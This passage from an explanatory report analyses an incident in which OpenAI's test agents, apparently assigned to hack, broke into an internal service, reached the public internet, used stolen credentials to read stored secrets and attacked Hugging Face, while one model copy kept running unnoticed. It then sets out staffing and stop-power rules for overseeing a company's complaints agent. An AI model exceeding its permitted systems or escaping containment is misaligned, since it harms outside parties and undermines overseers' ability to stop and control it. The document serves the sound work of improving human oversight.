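| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations. |
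| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly. |

The on-call staff had to make a difficult judgement on 27 June. The agents had been assigned to hack, so signs of hacking could look like good work. The staff needed to know which computers the agents were allowed to touch and what to do if they went further. We don't know how many similar alerts the staff had seen that were false alarms. But suspicion alone was a good reason to stop, because a pause would have done little more than waste computing time and delay the result. OpenAI does not identify who was responsible for the final decision that day.

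The restart on 7 July was probably the more important decision. By then, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into an internal service, and it had repaired the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it ten days earlier. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again. Whoever approved the restart should have been required to read the June alert and ask the responders what they had seen before approving it.

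Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI another chance to discover its agents' role in the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had described an attack by autonomous AI agents. He dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim. If someone there had also been responsible for checking whether its own agents were involved, OpenAI might have found out before 20 July.

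On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. OpenAI's staff did not initially know that the alert concerned the tests, so they had to diagnose the problem first. Meanwhile, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the tests, an agent solved the hacking challenge it had been given.

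Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model, and four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. Supervisors with full authority to stop a system can still miss a copy that nobody remembers is running.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signs. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and on who may pause systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. It is also building tools to halt tests across the company and to end them automatically if alerted staff do not respond quickly. These measures address the right problems, but several were still in development when OpenAI published the report.

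OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have helped only if the team had then stopped the tests. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

The account of these decisions comes largely from OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) publicly promised a review with outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. It also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June advice to continue and the five and a half hours on 19 July, the parts of the human response that most need an independent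 check.

### Whom to assign

Before the complaints agent starts work, the van company lists every agent and copy it runs and the systems each may use. It then makes four assignments for every hour an agent runs, and it does not run the agent unless all four are filled.

1. **A named person on duty.** The complaints clerk reviews samples, approves large refunds and receives the alarms. Her instructions state what the agent may touch, and anything outside that list is a reason to stop it, even if it seems to be helping with the task. A trained replacement takes over during her breaks.
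2. **An engineer on call.** He must answer within 15 minutes and be able to read the agent's logs from home. He finds out what the agent did and which other agents could do the same. The clerk does not wait for his diagnosis before stopping it.
3. **A holder of the stop power.** The clerk has this power, and the control-room supervisor can use it if the clerk is unavailable. One action must halt every copy and block its access to payments, customer records and e-mail. If neither of them acknowledges a serious alarm within five minutes, the agent stops automatically. The clerk and the engineer must both agree to a restart, after reading every earlier alert about that agent.
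4. **A contact for affected outsiders.** A customer-service manager has a telephone number on the company's website that someone answers day and night. She may warn a customer or another company as soon as there is good reason to think an agent has affected them, without waiting for the full explanation. When another company reports an attack or strange messages, she asks the engineer to check the agents' logs before anyone assumes that the cause lies elsewhere.

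The clerk may also have the authority to stop the agent, but she should not be the engineer or the outside contact, because during a serious failure she cannot watch the agent, search its logs and talk to a customer at the same time. If the problem spreads to several systems, everyone works under one incident commander.

Twice a year, as a drill, a manager from another depot rings the outside contact at night and reports that an agent has been sending strange requests to a shop's website. The company measures how long the contact takes to reach the clerk and how long the clerk takes to stop a test copy of the agent. If the whole process takes more than ten minutes, the real agent does not run at night until the company has fixed the delay.
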